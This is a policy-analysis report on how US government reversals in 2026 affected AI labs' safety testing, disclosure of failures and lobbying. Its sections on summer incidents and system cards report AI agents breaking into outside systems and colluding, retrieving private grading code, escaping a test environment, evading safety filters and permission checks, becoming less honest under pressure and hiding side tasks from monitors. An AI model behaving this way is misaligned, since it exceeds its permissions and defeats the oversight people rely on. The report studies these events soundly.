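If the loss is 100 and care costs k = 8, care is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of the loss by more than 0.08. Lowering the chance from 0.30 to 0.20 saves the lab 10 on average, which is more than the care costs, but lowering it only to 0.27 saves just 3.

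A harsher penalty can make up for a weak connection between care and intervention. If the loss from intervention is 300, lowering its probability from 0.30 to 0.27 reduces the expected loss by 9, which is enough to make the lab take care. But if intervention is arbitrary, so that care doesn't affect its probability, no penalty is large enough. A lab that faces a 0.30 chance of intervention however it behaves gains nothing by testing more. Raising that chance to 0.60 for every lab increases the expected loss but gives no lab a reason to be more careful.

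Pollution inspectors can reward careful firms by visiting clean factories less often. Innes and Sam (2008) list the prospect of fewer inspections and enforcement actions among the possible reasons why firms volunteer to cut pollution. Inspections are frequent enough for a firm to learn whether good behaviour is rewarded, but AI labs have seen only a handful of interventions, each in different circumstances.

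Fable 5 is a discouraging case for a lab that hopes care will protect it. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It also widened what it calls the safety margin, the many probably harmless requests that its filters deliberately block so that a user who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. According to Anthropic, Amazon's bypass reached only this margin.

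A filter with a wider safety margin blocks more harmless requests. This leaves more ways to get blocked requests past it, and a critic can call each of them a bypass. Officials who consider only whether a bypass exists, and not what it unlocks, could judge a cautious model to be worse than a lax one.

Mowshowitz also quotes the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who noticed that none of the early reports mentioned technical experts from CAISI or the National Security Agency taking part in the decision. Experts may have taken part without reporters hearing of it. But if the people best able to judge safeguards have no say, better safeguards can't do much to lower the chance of intervention.

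If the lesson of June was to comply first and argue later, as even Mowshowitz advised, labs learned more about obeying the government than about testing their models. A lab following this advice would make sure that it could withdraw a model within the hour and that officials could reach its chief executive, but neither step would have exposed the bypass any sooner. OpenAI gave officials a month of previews before GPT-5.6, and its experience suggests that early cooperation may at least soften an intervention, though it did not prevent one.

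Labs that have read the government's unpublished framework may now have a better idea of which precautions would satisfy officials. The threat of intervention can frighten other developers too, but they can't tell from it what to improve.

### Anthropic's promises of 30 June

Anthropic changed its conduct after the directive. It trained the filter that blocks Amazon's bypass and began setting up a team to watch around the clock for reports of new bypasses. When the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, the company also made four commitments.

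It promised to give officials earlier access to models that are a significant advance in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with its technical staff working beside the government's testers. It also promised to investigate serious safeguard bypasses and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government, and show officials its reports on attackers before publishing them. It said it would set up joint research teams with the government, supply computing power for their work, and help develop a voluntary security standard for all frontier labs.

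This fits the deterrence view, but the directive can't be the only cause. Anthropic wrote that the commitments combined new proposals with existing work, and it had already been testing models with US agencies for nearly two years. The first three commitments concern what the company gives the government, and none of them requires it to tell the public more.

Some of the extra caution inconvenienced users. The new filter blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging, and passed them to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Anthropic did not say how many more requests this affected, but promised to reduce the number. Whether the filter also made users safer depends on whose account of the bypass is right. If the bypass exposed only routine defensive work, as Anthropic maintains, the company made its product worse mainly to satisfy officials. If the officials'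 alarm was justified, the added safety may have been worth the inconvenience.

### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the safety accord that he called morally binding. Its formal name is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, though the White House also calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four things that each should have:

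1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. They should cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
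4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. When Trump named the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI, he listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices.

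The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the accord got deadlines in early December, when the White House's AI task force met the six companies. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, with further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is still no penalty for missing a deadline.

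Much depends on who the auditors are. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called the clause about them a "giant loophole" and asked who would audit the auditors. Her question is a good one, although she runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements. The auditors could build on existing work. In 2025, a start-up called AIUC published a framework for AI safety audits, with advice from several prominent AI companies (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

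Supporters of self-regulation liked the result. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, called it a positive step in many ways but noted that it left questions unanswered. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters it was only "a start".

The accord does not seem to be a product of fear of government intervention. Deutscher notes that the six companies already followed several of its practices. Rugaber and colleagues report that on the day the companies signed it, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for guardrails. He continued to oppose federal legislation, and Congress was deadlocked. The immediate pressure came from a series of incidents in which the companies' models had broken into outside computer systems, not from the June directive.

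Thomas Lyon, one of the three economists behind the theory of self-regulation under threat, also described another way such agreements arise. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) argued that a government may offer companies publicity and modest help for meeting voluntary goals because political opposition has ruled out anything stronger. The agreement is then a weak substitute for regulation rather than a cheap way to get the same result. The Joint Commitment resembles this kind of agreement more closely than one made under threat of regulation. Its signers did write that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law over time, which leaves a distant threat in place.

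Lawsuits may do more than the accord to make labs careful. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over a break-in by its models at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Courts can be unpredictable too, but taking precautions usually gives a company a better defence, whereas the June directive did not tie consequences to how careful a lab had been.

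### The case for competition

According to the competition view, labs would have behaved much the same if the government had never changed course. The best evidence for this view comes from before the directive.

Some of Anthropic's secrecy predates the directive. Fable 5 never shows customers its raw chain of thought, the text a model produces while it works through a problem, and InfoQ reports that they get a summary at most. Anthropic had built this in by the launch on 9 June, so it can't have been a response to the directive, which came three days later. InfoQ does not give the company's reason, but fear of distillation is an obvious candidate. Anthropic's decision to withhold the first version of Mythos also came before the directive.

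OpenAI was active in Washington before the directive too. It published a blueprint for federal AI law on 2 June, the week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders, according to Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Among other things, the company proposed writing recent and pending state laws into federal law. A lab that does business in every state has a commercial reason to want this whatever the White House does. It may also want to raise its rivals' costs, which Innes and Sam note is sometimes why firms encourage tighter standards. Trump's sudden cancellation of his May order could have added some urgency, but OpenAI is unlikely to have written a full legislative proposal in the twelve days between the cancellation and the blueprint.

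Commercial pressure also affects how long labs test. *The New York Times* reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. Duball writes that emails seen by the newspaper showed the executives calling for faster testing. Their reported behavior fits a company worried about falling behind. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, blames "race dynamics" for unsafe decisions across the industry and wants legal liability and regulation to change those dynamics.

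Labs also need enormous amounts of capital. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a public share sale laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors who pay such prices expect rapid growth, which makes a late launch expensive. But the need for capital can also encourage openness and caution. Anthropic warned in the same prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", because a company selling shares can get into serious trouble for hiding risks from buyers. OpenAI said it would postpone its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions".

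Chinese competition makes delay look worse to both companies and officials. At the September signing, Trump described a two-country race with no "second place". Even Amodei, the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down, said companies should "win safely".

Competition can matter more even if the government's threat is real, because rivals make care more expensive. Suppose the extra testing in the earlier example takes two weeks, and a close competitor takes sales worth 6 from the lab in each of them. The cost of testing then rises from 8 to 20. If intervention would cost the lab 100, lowering its chance from 0.30 to 0.20 saves only 10 on average, so the lab skips testing that it would have done without a rival.

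Competition alone would be a poor explanation if all the labs changed their behaviour in the second half of June 2026, because they were competing just as hard in May as in July. It also doesn't explain why a lab would choose to stop a launch. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and Altman said the next day that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". He may have had officials in mind, since the White House meeting was a day away. But he also had lawsuits, hacking incidents and a damaging newspaper story to think about, and he may have thought the model wasn't safe.

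### What each view predicts

Almost any lab behaviour fits at least two of the five views about reversals, so the useful predictions are those that follow from only one view.

| View | Distinctive prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals punish candour | Labs publish fewer awkward safety results, especially ones that outsiders can't discover | Labs go on publishing such results after a rival loses a model |
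| Reversals reward access | Labs spend more on reaching the few officials who decide cases, and less once rules bind those officials | Spending follows elections and bills in Congress, and doesn't respond to reversals |
| Reversals make waiting pay | Labs hold back finished models unasked while rules are pending, then launch several close together | Labs launch on schedule while rules are pending |
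| Intervention makes labs careful | Labs test more and fix more flaws, especially where officials have made clear what they object to | Labs comply faster but test no more than before |
| Competition matters more | Labs change course after rivals' launches, funding rounds and copying, whatever the government has just done | Labs change course right after a reversal, when little in the market has changed |

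The kind of information a lab stops publishing can indicate whether it is more worried about competitors or officials. A lab that fears copying will hide its training methods and its models' reasoning, but it has little commercial reason to hide how often a safeguard failed, unless the number would put off customers. A lab that fears officials has more reason to hide safeguard failures than training methods or model reasoning.

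How a lab used the extra time before a late launch helps explain the delay. If it brought in more testers and fixed the problems they found, the delay supports the deterrence view. If the model was finished and lawyers were waiting for a framework, a better explanation is that the lab wanted to keep its options open. If the lab's own engineers were using the model every day to build the next one, the lab may have been in no hurry to share it with competitors.

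Comparing labs also helps to test the two views, although imperfectly, because every lab watched the events of June. A lab that reacts mainly to competitors should behave much the same whether or not the government has singled it out, but fear of officials should be greatest at Anthropic, which the government has already punished.

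## Have labs disclosed less, or disclosed to different people?

Since the June directive, Anthropic and OpenAI have kept publishing embarrassing findings about their models' safety, and Anthropic has promised to tell the US government more in private. The clearest loss of disclosure came in September, when the White House asked both companies to keep new models from British government testers. AI companies had already become less open before the directive, but they mostly withheld details about how they build their models rather than how the models fail.

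### Falling scores before June 2026

Academics at Stanford and several other American universities have scored AI companies' openness since 2023 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. (A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that people adapt to many tasks.) *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the most recent edition, scored 13 companies on 100 items of information. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and release, and 36 concern how people use it and how the company deals with misuse. A company scores a point for each item it discloses in enough detail.

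The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Among the frontier labs, Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29.

The average score exaggerates the decline. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new items and set a higher bar for several old ones, so a company could lose points without disclosing any less. It also included four companies for the first time, all with low scores: DeepSeek got 32 points, Alibaba 26, and Midjourney and xAI 14 each. Without these four, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

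The drop in cooperation with the researchers is better evidence that companies were becoming more reticent. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report on their own practices, but only 30% did in 2025. Anthropic was among those that stopped, so the researchers compiled its information themselves. A few companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously disclosed. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed how much computing power and energy it used in training, but in 2025 it did not.

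The companies were most secretive about training data, computing power and how customers use their models. Competitors could learn a good deal from all three, and secrecy about data may also protect the companies from copyright claims, one of which cost Anthropic $1.5 billion to settle. Fear of a crackdown does not explain this secrecy well, because the US government spent 2025 loosening its AI policy. Most companies published results from tests of their models' abilities and risks, though often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

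The differences between companies are also much larger than the year-to-year change. IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14 under the same government. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* attributes the scores mainly to how much each company cares about transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

From July to September 2026, four leading developers disclosed or confirmed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. OpenAI's case seems to have come out first. In July, its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR (2026) investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating and about 700 of them had joined the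 attack.

Anthropic made its first disclosure on 30 July and had described four incidents by 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it explained that it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It also judged that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, though it found no attempt at concealment. Meta confirmed a similar case in August, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google followed in September, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

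These disclosures suggest that the events of June did not frighten the industry into silence, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. A company whose systems have been entered may notice and has good reason to complain. As the disclosure condition implies, a lab gains little by hiding something that others will probably discover.

Findings that no victim could have reported are better evidence. OpenAI also described a 19 July incident in which five agents ran commands on its own research computers and retrieved private grading code, according to a passage quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic published results from one of its simulations, in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in about 30%. Anthropic warned that the simulation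 does not predict how often this would happen in real use.

Disclosure was not always prompt. *AI oversight emerges as labs ask, Washington resists* (Linford, 2026), a daily newsletter, carried the headline that an OpenAI agent had reached an Australian portal and that Australia had not been alerted for months. If that is right, OpenAI was open about the Hugging Face case while people affected by the Australian one knew nothing. A count of published incidents would miss such a delay.

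The federal government reacted more mildly to the break-ins than it had to the bypass of Fable 5. There is no public sign that the Commerce Department considered another directive, and both OpenAI and Anthropic released new flagship models in early September. On 9 October the White House's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A lab trying to learn from these responses would have been confused, because officials had withdrawn a model over a bypass that may have been minor, then left models on sale after their developers admitted to breaking into other companies.

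On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The state is suing over the attack, not over OpenAI's account of it, but OpenAI had publicly called the break-in a "warning shot", which may hurt its defence. If the suit makes labs more guarded, the effect will appear in how they describe the next incident. That would be an effect of ordinary litigation, which has little to do with abrupt changes of policy.

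### Anthropic's system cards before and after the directive

Anthropic published system cards for its flagship models both before and after the directive, which allows a fairly close comparison. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated 9 June, three days before the directive. The *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, is dated 1 September, less than three months after it.

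| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (9 June) | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | UK AISI, METR, Andon Labs and others | METR and others, with no section on UK AISI |
| Reported failures | Five detailed examples of unreliable work, among other faults | An escape from a test environment and less honesty under pressure, among other faults |
| Use inside Anthropic | Monitoring results and four examples of use | Monitoring results, including evasion of safety checks |
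| Risk from misaligned behaviour | Very low | Low |

In September, Anthropic volunteered several findings that outsiders could hardly have made themselves. Its internal monitoring had caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters and permission checks, though in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it examined. An outside tester had seen the model get out of its test environment and read files beyond it, which Anthropic reported even though it rated the incident as minor. Anthropic also said that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and that it thought the model might be harder to monitor because it was so good at carrying out side tasks undetected.

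Anthropic's September card counts against the view that reversals punish candour. If they did, we would expect labs to publish fewer findings of this kind, especially Anthropic, which had the most reason to be afraid.

The company's overall rating of the risk got worse too. It moved from "very low" to "low" because the summer's incidents had left Anthropic less certain about how its models behave. (Anthropic had also written "low" in the summary of the June card at first. It changed this to "very low" on 25 June, while both models were off the market, to match the rest of the card.)

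The September card is less detailed in other places. In June, Anthropic devoted six pages to how Mythos 5 fell short of human researchers, including a case in which the model tried to pass its code off as a person's to avoid a second review. The equivalent passage in September is about one page long and no longer includes the examples of how staff used the model.

This might be caution, but there are more ordinary explanations. Fable 5.1 was an update to an existing model, and Anthropic's cards describe what has changed since its last general report on risk. The latest such report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and has sections on unreleased models, the review before staff start using a model, and how the company monitors that use. Anthropic redacted parts of the public version, so some of what it knows about internal use reached a smaller audience.

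Some of the vagueness in Anthropic's cards was there before the directive. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the June card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula found that Anthropic had stopped giving certain details about contamination, which is a model's exposure to test questions during training. It also objected that Anthropic had put a reassuring headline over UK AISI's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to undermine safety research tasks. Even so, Simula judged Anthropic more informative than OpenAI and Google about contamination and about how its models compare with other companies' models.

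Anthropic's later cards still draw complaints about presentation. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the November card, which again included a report from METR. He titled one section "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2", referring to Anthropic's assessment of how far its models can automate research. He was accusing Anthropic of spin, which is possible even when a lab discloses all the facts.

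### OpenAI's cards

OpenAI's cards show even less sign of reduced disclosure. OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card during the restricted preview, about two weeks after the directive to Anthropic. It has sections on tests by UK AISI and by Apollo Research, a group that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same two organisations tested OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI found that Astra sometimes acted outside the scope of its task even when that scope was explicit. OpenAI reported that the model's reasoning had become shorter and harder to monitor.

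OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it six days later. The revision added an explanation of how one of its tests related to the Hugging Face break-in, and a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable. Both additions suggest that OpenAI was not trying to make people forget the break-in.

OpenAI had less to cut, though. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, called that card "a light read" by his standards and said it lacked many things Anthropic includes. As in the Transparency Index, the gap between the two companies seems larger than any change either made over the summer.

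### The White House and the British testers

The most obvious omission from Anthropic's September card is any finding from UK AISI, which had not tested the model before release. The June card had four sections on the institute's findings, covering the model's hacking ability, the strength of its safeguards, its alignment and how easily people can monitor its reasoning. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. The exclusion therefore did not come straight after the directive, since Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5 in late July without leaving the institute out.

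Ticong reports that weeks before Mythos 5.1 came out, UK AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 test runs, and that 17 of the 19 involved Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic acknowledged the episode in August, admitted that its security controls and its model had both failed, and paused some outside cybersecurity tests.

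The Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had not given the institute its next model. Anthropic may have been avoiding another bad result, but another possible explanation emerged on 24 September. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

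A senior US official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Consistent with this account, Anthropic said when it announced Mythos 5.1 that the model was available only to certain US organisations and that the company was working with the government to widen access.

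Two facts fit that explanation less well. UK AISI was able to test Mythos 5, even though American officials had also limited that model to selected US organisations. And OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, published two days after Anthropic's, apparently included the institute's findings. Perhaps the US government had finished testing Astra in time but not Mythos 5.1, or perhaps the request came later than the official implied and Anthropic had first held back on its own. The rest of the September card makes a cover-up unlikely, but Anthropic may have wanted to avoid upsetting Washington again. If so, the June directive reduced disclosure by making Anthropic more obedient, though the company remained as candid about its own findings.

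The request also extended beyond Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked it to three models the companies launched on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

The administration then changed its mind, and on 11 October The Telegraph reported that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Butcher writes that the White House had "ordered" the companies to stop sharing models, whereas Politico and Reuters describe a request. The Telegraph's report came 17 days after the first report of the request.

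The British testers lost the chance to test models in the weeks before launch, when their findings are most useful. According to Ticong, Anthropic said in 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, along with versions it never released and internal security information. It also said their findings had led it to change its defences. Tests after launch can still expose a flaw, but by then customers are already using the model. The public also lost information, because much of what UK AISI finds reaches readers through the labs' own cards, such as the finding that Mythos 5 was more likely to undermine safety research.

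In this case it was a government that reduced disclosure, first by making an unannounced request and then by leaving companies unsure whether the request still applied. If the reports that Senator Budd asked about in June are right, officials did something similar to CAISI. The framework that would show what labs must now tell the government has not been published.

### What the US government now sees first

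American officials gained access while the British lost it. When Anthropic announced the return of Fable 5, it wrote that it had spent ten weeks working with two White House offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies as they developed the approach in the 2 June order. Much of that work came before the directive, so the directive did not create this private channel, though it probably widened it. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its models and to take part in the government's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

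So far, this private disclosure seems to add to what Anthropic publishes rather than replace it. The company told officials more after June and still put awkward results in its September card. But private disclosure could still replace publication later, because Anthropic has promised to show officials its reports on attackers before publishing them, which gives the government a chance to ask for changes or a delay. If officials did so often, the public would see fewer or blander reports.

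Outsiders can compare two system cards, but they would struggle to notice if a company told an agency more than it told the public, because they don't have the draft the agency saw to compare with the published report.

### What managers tell investors when policy is uncertain

Research on ordinary companies suggests that uncertainty can make firms more open. In *The effect of economic policy uncertainty on investor information asymmetry and management disclosures*, Nagar, Schoenfeld and Wellman (2019) compared the behaviour of listed American companies with an index of economic policy uncertainty based heavily on how often newspapers write about the subject.

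The gap between the prices at which traders would buy and sell a company's shares widened when uncertainty rose. Traders widen this gap when they fear that the person on the other side of the trade knows more than they do. Managers responded by voluntarily disclosing more, which offset only part of the widening.

Uncertainty makes investors nervous, which makes it more expensive for a company to raise money, so managers try to calm investors by giving them information. In terms of the disclosure condition, uncertainty raised the benefit of disclosing.

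AI labs also have investors to reassure, and the argument applies better as Anthropic and OpenAI move towards selling shares to the public. This pressure produces documents like Anthropic's prospectus, which warns of catastrophic risks. But investors mostly want to know about revenue, costs and lawsuits, and a table showing how often a model deceives its testers may not reassure them.

The audience matters even more. The managers in the study were speaking to investors about uncertainty that came from the government, and an earnings forecast was unlikely to make officials change policy towards their company. A lab that publishes a dangerous test result is informing the officials who might withdraw its model. The study therefore undermines the general claim that policy uncertainty makes companies secretive, but it provides little evidence about cases where the disclosure itself might bring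 a penalty.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

American aviation has dealt with that second problem directly. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a Virginia mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the approach in the same way and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA pilots.

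The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the following year, and promised not to punish most people who used it. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licences. So in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. It still runs the scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its staff remove identifying details, then publish the reports in a database anyone can search. The system has received more than two million reports.

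The protection has limits. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unfit to fly.
3. The FAA has not found the pilot guilty of another violation in the past five years.
4. The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

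The number of reports suggests that people will admit mistakes when it is safe and useful to them. It doesn't show how many reports people would have sent without the protection. Because reporting is voluntary, the database also can't show how common any particular mistake is.

The division of labour between the FAA and NASA has a parallel in AI. CAISI belongs to the department that issued the June directive, so a lab that confides in it is in roughly the position of a pilot writing to the FAA in 1975. UK AISI is more like NASA. It tests models by agreement and cannot take one off the market, so labs had less reason to fear it than CAISI. The White House cut off UK AISI in September.

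Other parts of the scheme would be harder to copy. There are hundreds of thousands of American pilots but only a handful of frontier labs, so readers would recognize Anthropic in a report about a model with Mythos's abilities even if its name were removed. The people who report to NASA are individuals describing a slip, whereas a lab would often be describing the result of a deliberate business decision, such as launching a model whose safeguards it knew to be imperfect. The exclusion for crimes and accidents might also rule out cases like the Hugging Face break-in, which are the ones the public most needs to hear about.

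The scheme would better suit near misses, such as a model that got out of a test environment without reaching anyone else's systems. Anthropic reported one in September without any protection. Other labs may have had similar cases and not reported them, and a promise of leniency would be aimed at those labs. The 9 October requirement takes the opposite approach by making reporting mandatory, and The Straits Times mentions no protection for labs that report.

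### Records that would settle the question

A fair test would compare the same items in every flagship system card from all the major labs from 2025 onwards. It would record which outsiders tested the model and for how long, which failures the lab reported, and what the lab disclosed about its own use of the model. If the June directive made labs more secretive, Anthropic's cards should have lost more of this information than those of Google or Meta, whose models the government did not restrict. The next Transparency Index could help if its researchers keep the 2025 items, because it would then give the first comparable scores from before and after the directive.

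For incidents, the most useful figure is how many days after discovering a problem a lab first tells the people affected, officials and the public. Recording a separate date for each group would show whether the lab was telling fewer people or only telling them in a different order. CAISI and UK AISI could publish a list of the models they received, with dates, without revealing what they found.

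Even complete dates would not show a lab's reasons. Drafts of system cards would be better evidence, especially if someone had deleted a result and explained why. Companies don't publish these drafts, but a court can order them to hand over internal documents. California's lawyers will presumably ask for OpenAI's records from the weeks around the Hugging Face break-in. Those records may show whether anyone at the company argued for disclosing less because of what had happened to Anthropic in June.

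## Has political spending by AI labs risen because of reversals?

Anthropic and OpenAI spent record sums on federal lobbying in 2026, but much of the increase continued a trend that began in 2024. Anthropic also lobbied on the issues that had got it into trouble with the government, which is better evidence of a response to the reversals than its total spending. AI companies and investors put far more money into the November midterms, mostly over the separate question of whether states or Congress should regulate AI.

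### Lobbying by quarter

The table shows the two labs' reported spending on federal lobbying, in millions of dollars. Anthropic's figures up to early 2026 come from Legilist, a site that compiles lobbying records. OpenAI's figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Ithildin, an unofficial compilation. Fortune (2026) and Quartz (2026) reported the remaining figures.

| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI | Main US policy events |
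|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 0.10 | 0.34 | |
| Q2 2024 | 0.15 | 0.48 | |
| Q3 2024 | 0.22 | 0.43 | |
| Q4 2024 | 0.25 | 0.51 | |
| Q1 2025 | 0.36 | 0.56 | Reversal: Trump revokes Biden's AI order |
| Q2 2025 | 0.92 | 0.62 | Reversal: end of the diffusion rule |
| Q3 2025 | 1.01 | 0.92 | Senate drops a ban on state AI laws |
| Q4 2025 | 0.84 | 0.89 | Trump's order against state AI laws |
| Q1 2026 | 1.56 | 1.02 | Reversal: Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
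| Q2 2026 | 1.97 | 1.20 | Reversal: June directive and GPT-5.6 limits |

Some published totals are higher because they add the fees that outside lobbying firms report separately, which may count some of the money twice.

Anthropic's spending rose ninefold between the start of 2024 and the spring of 2025, before any US official had threatened the company. One of its biggest jumps came in the second quarter of 2025, when Congress was considering a ban on state AI laws. OpenAI and Google supported the ban and Anthropic opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. The diffusion rule also ended that quarter, but few companies objected.

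The Examiner's figures don't fit the simple link between conflict and spending that its headline suggests. The newspaper describes a public row in late 2025, in which David Sacks accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of fear-mongering. Anthropic's lobbying spending fell that quarter for the first time since 2023.

### Was there a break in 2026?

Whether Anthropic's 2026 spending looks unusual depends on how one projects its earlier growth. One method extends the straight line that best fits each lab's spending in 2024 and 2025, adding the same number of dollars every quarter. The other applies a constant percentage growth rate, about 41% a quarter for Anthropic and 14% for OpenAI. The results, in millions of dollars, differ greatly for Anthropic.

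| | Actual | Same dollar growth | Same percentage growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Q1 2026 | 1.56 | 1.11 | 1.67 |
| Anthropic, Q2 2026 | 1.97 | 1.25 | 2.36 |
| OpenAI, Q1 2026 | 1.02 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| OpenAI, Q2 2026 | 1.20 | 1.03 | 1.17 |

OpenAI spent close to what either method predicts. Anthropic spent well above the straight-line projection and somewhat below the percentage-growth projection. New lobbying teams often grow by large percentages because they start with two or three people, but growth of 41% a quarter can't last. At that rate Anthropic would outspend Meta by mid-2027. The right projection is probably somewhere between the two, so the Pentagon dispute may have had a modest effect, but these figures don't establish one.

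The second quarter is a poor test of the June directive because the Commerce Department sent it with only 18 days of the quarter left. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog POGO, found that Anthropic, OpenAI and the chip-maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the first full quarter afterwards, July to September, 23% more than in the previous quarter. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined spending had also risen by 23% in the second quarter, according to Quartz. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because POGO's includes Nvidia and seems to count outside firms, but they don't suggest that spending grew faster after June.

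Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its lobbying spending. Figures from its share-sale documents, reported in Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic, üçüncü çeyrekte yaklaşık 17 milyar dolar gelir elde etti*, imply that revenue rose from about $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. For every $1,000 of revenue, the company spent about $1.09 on lobbying in the first period and 22 cents in the second. A company's lobbying needn't grow in proportion to its sales, but Anthropic could easily afford the increase without any new fear of the government.

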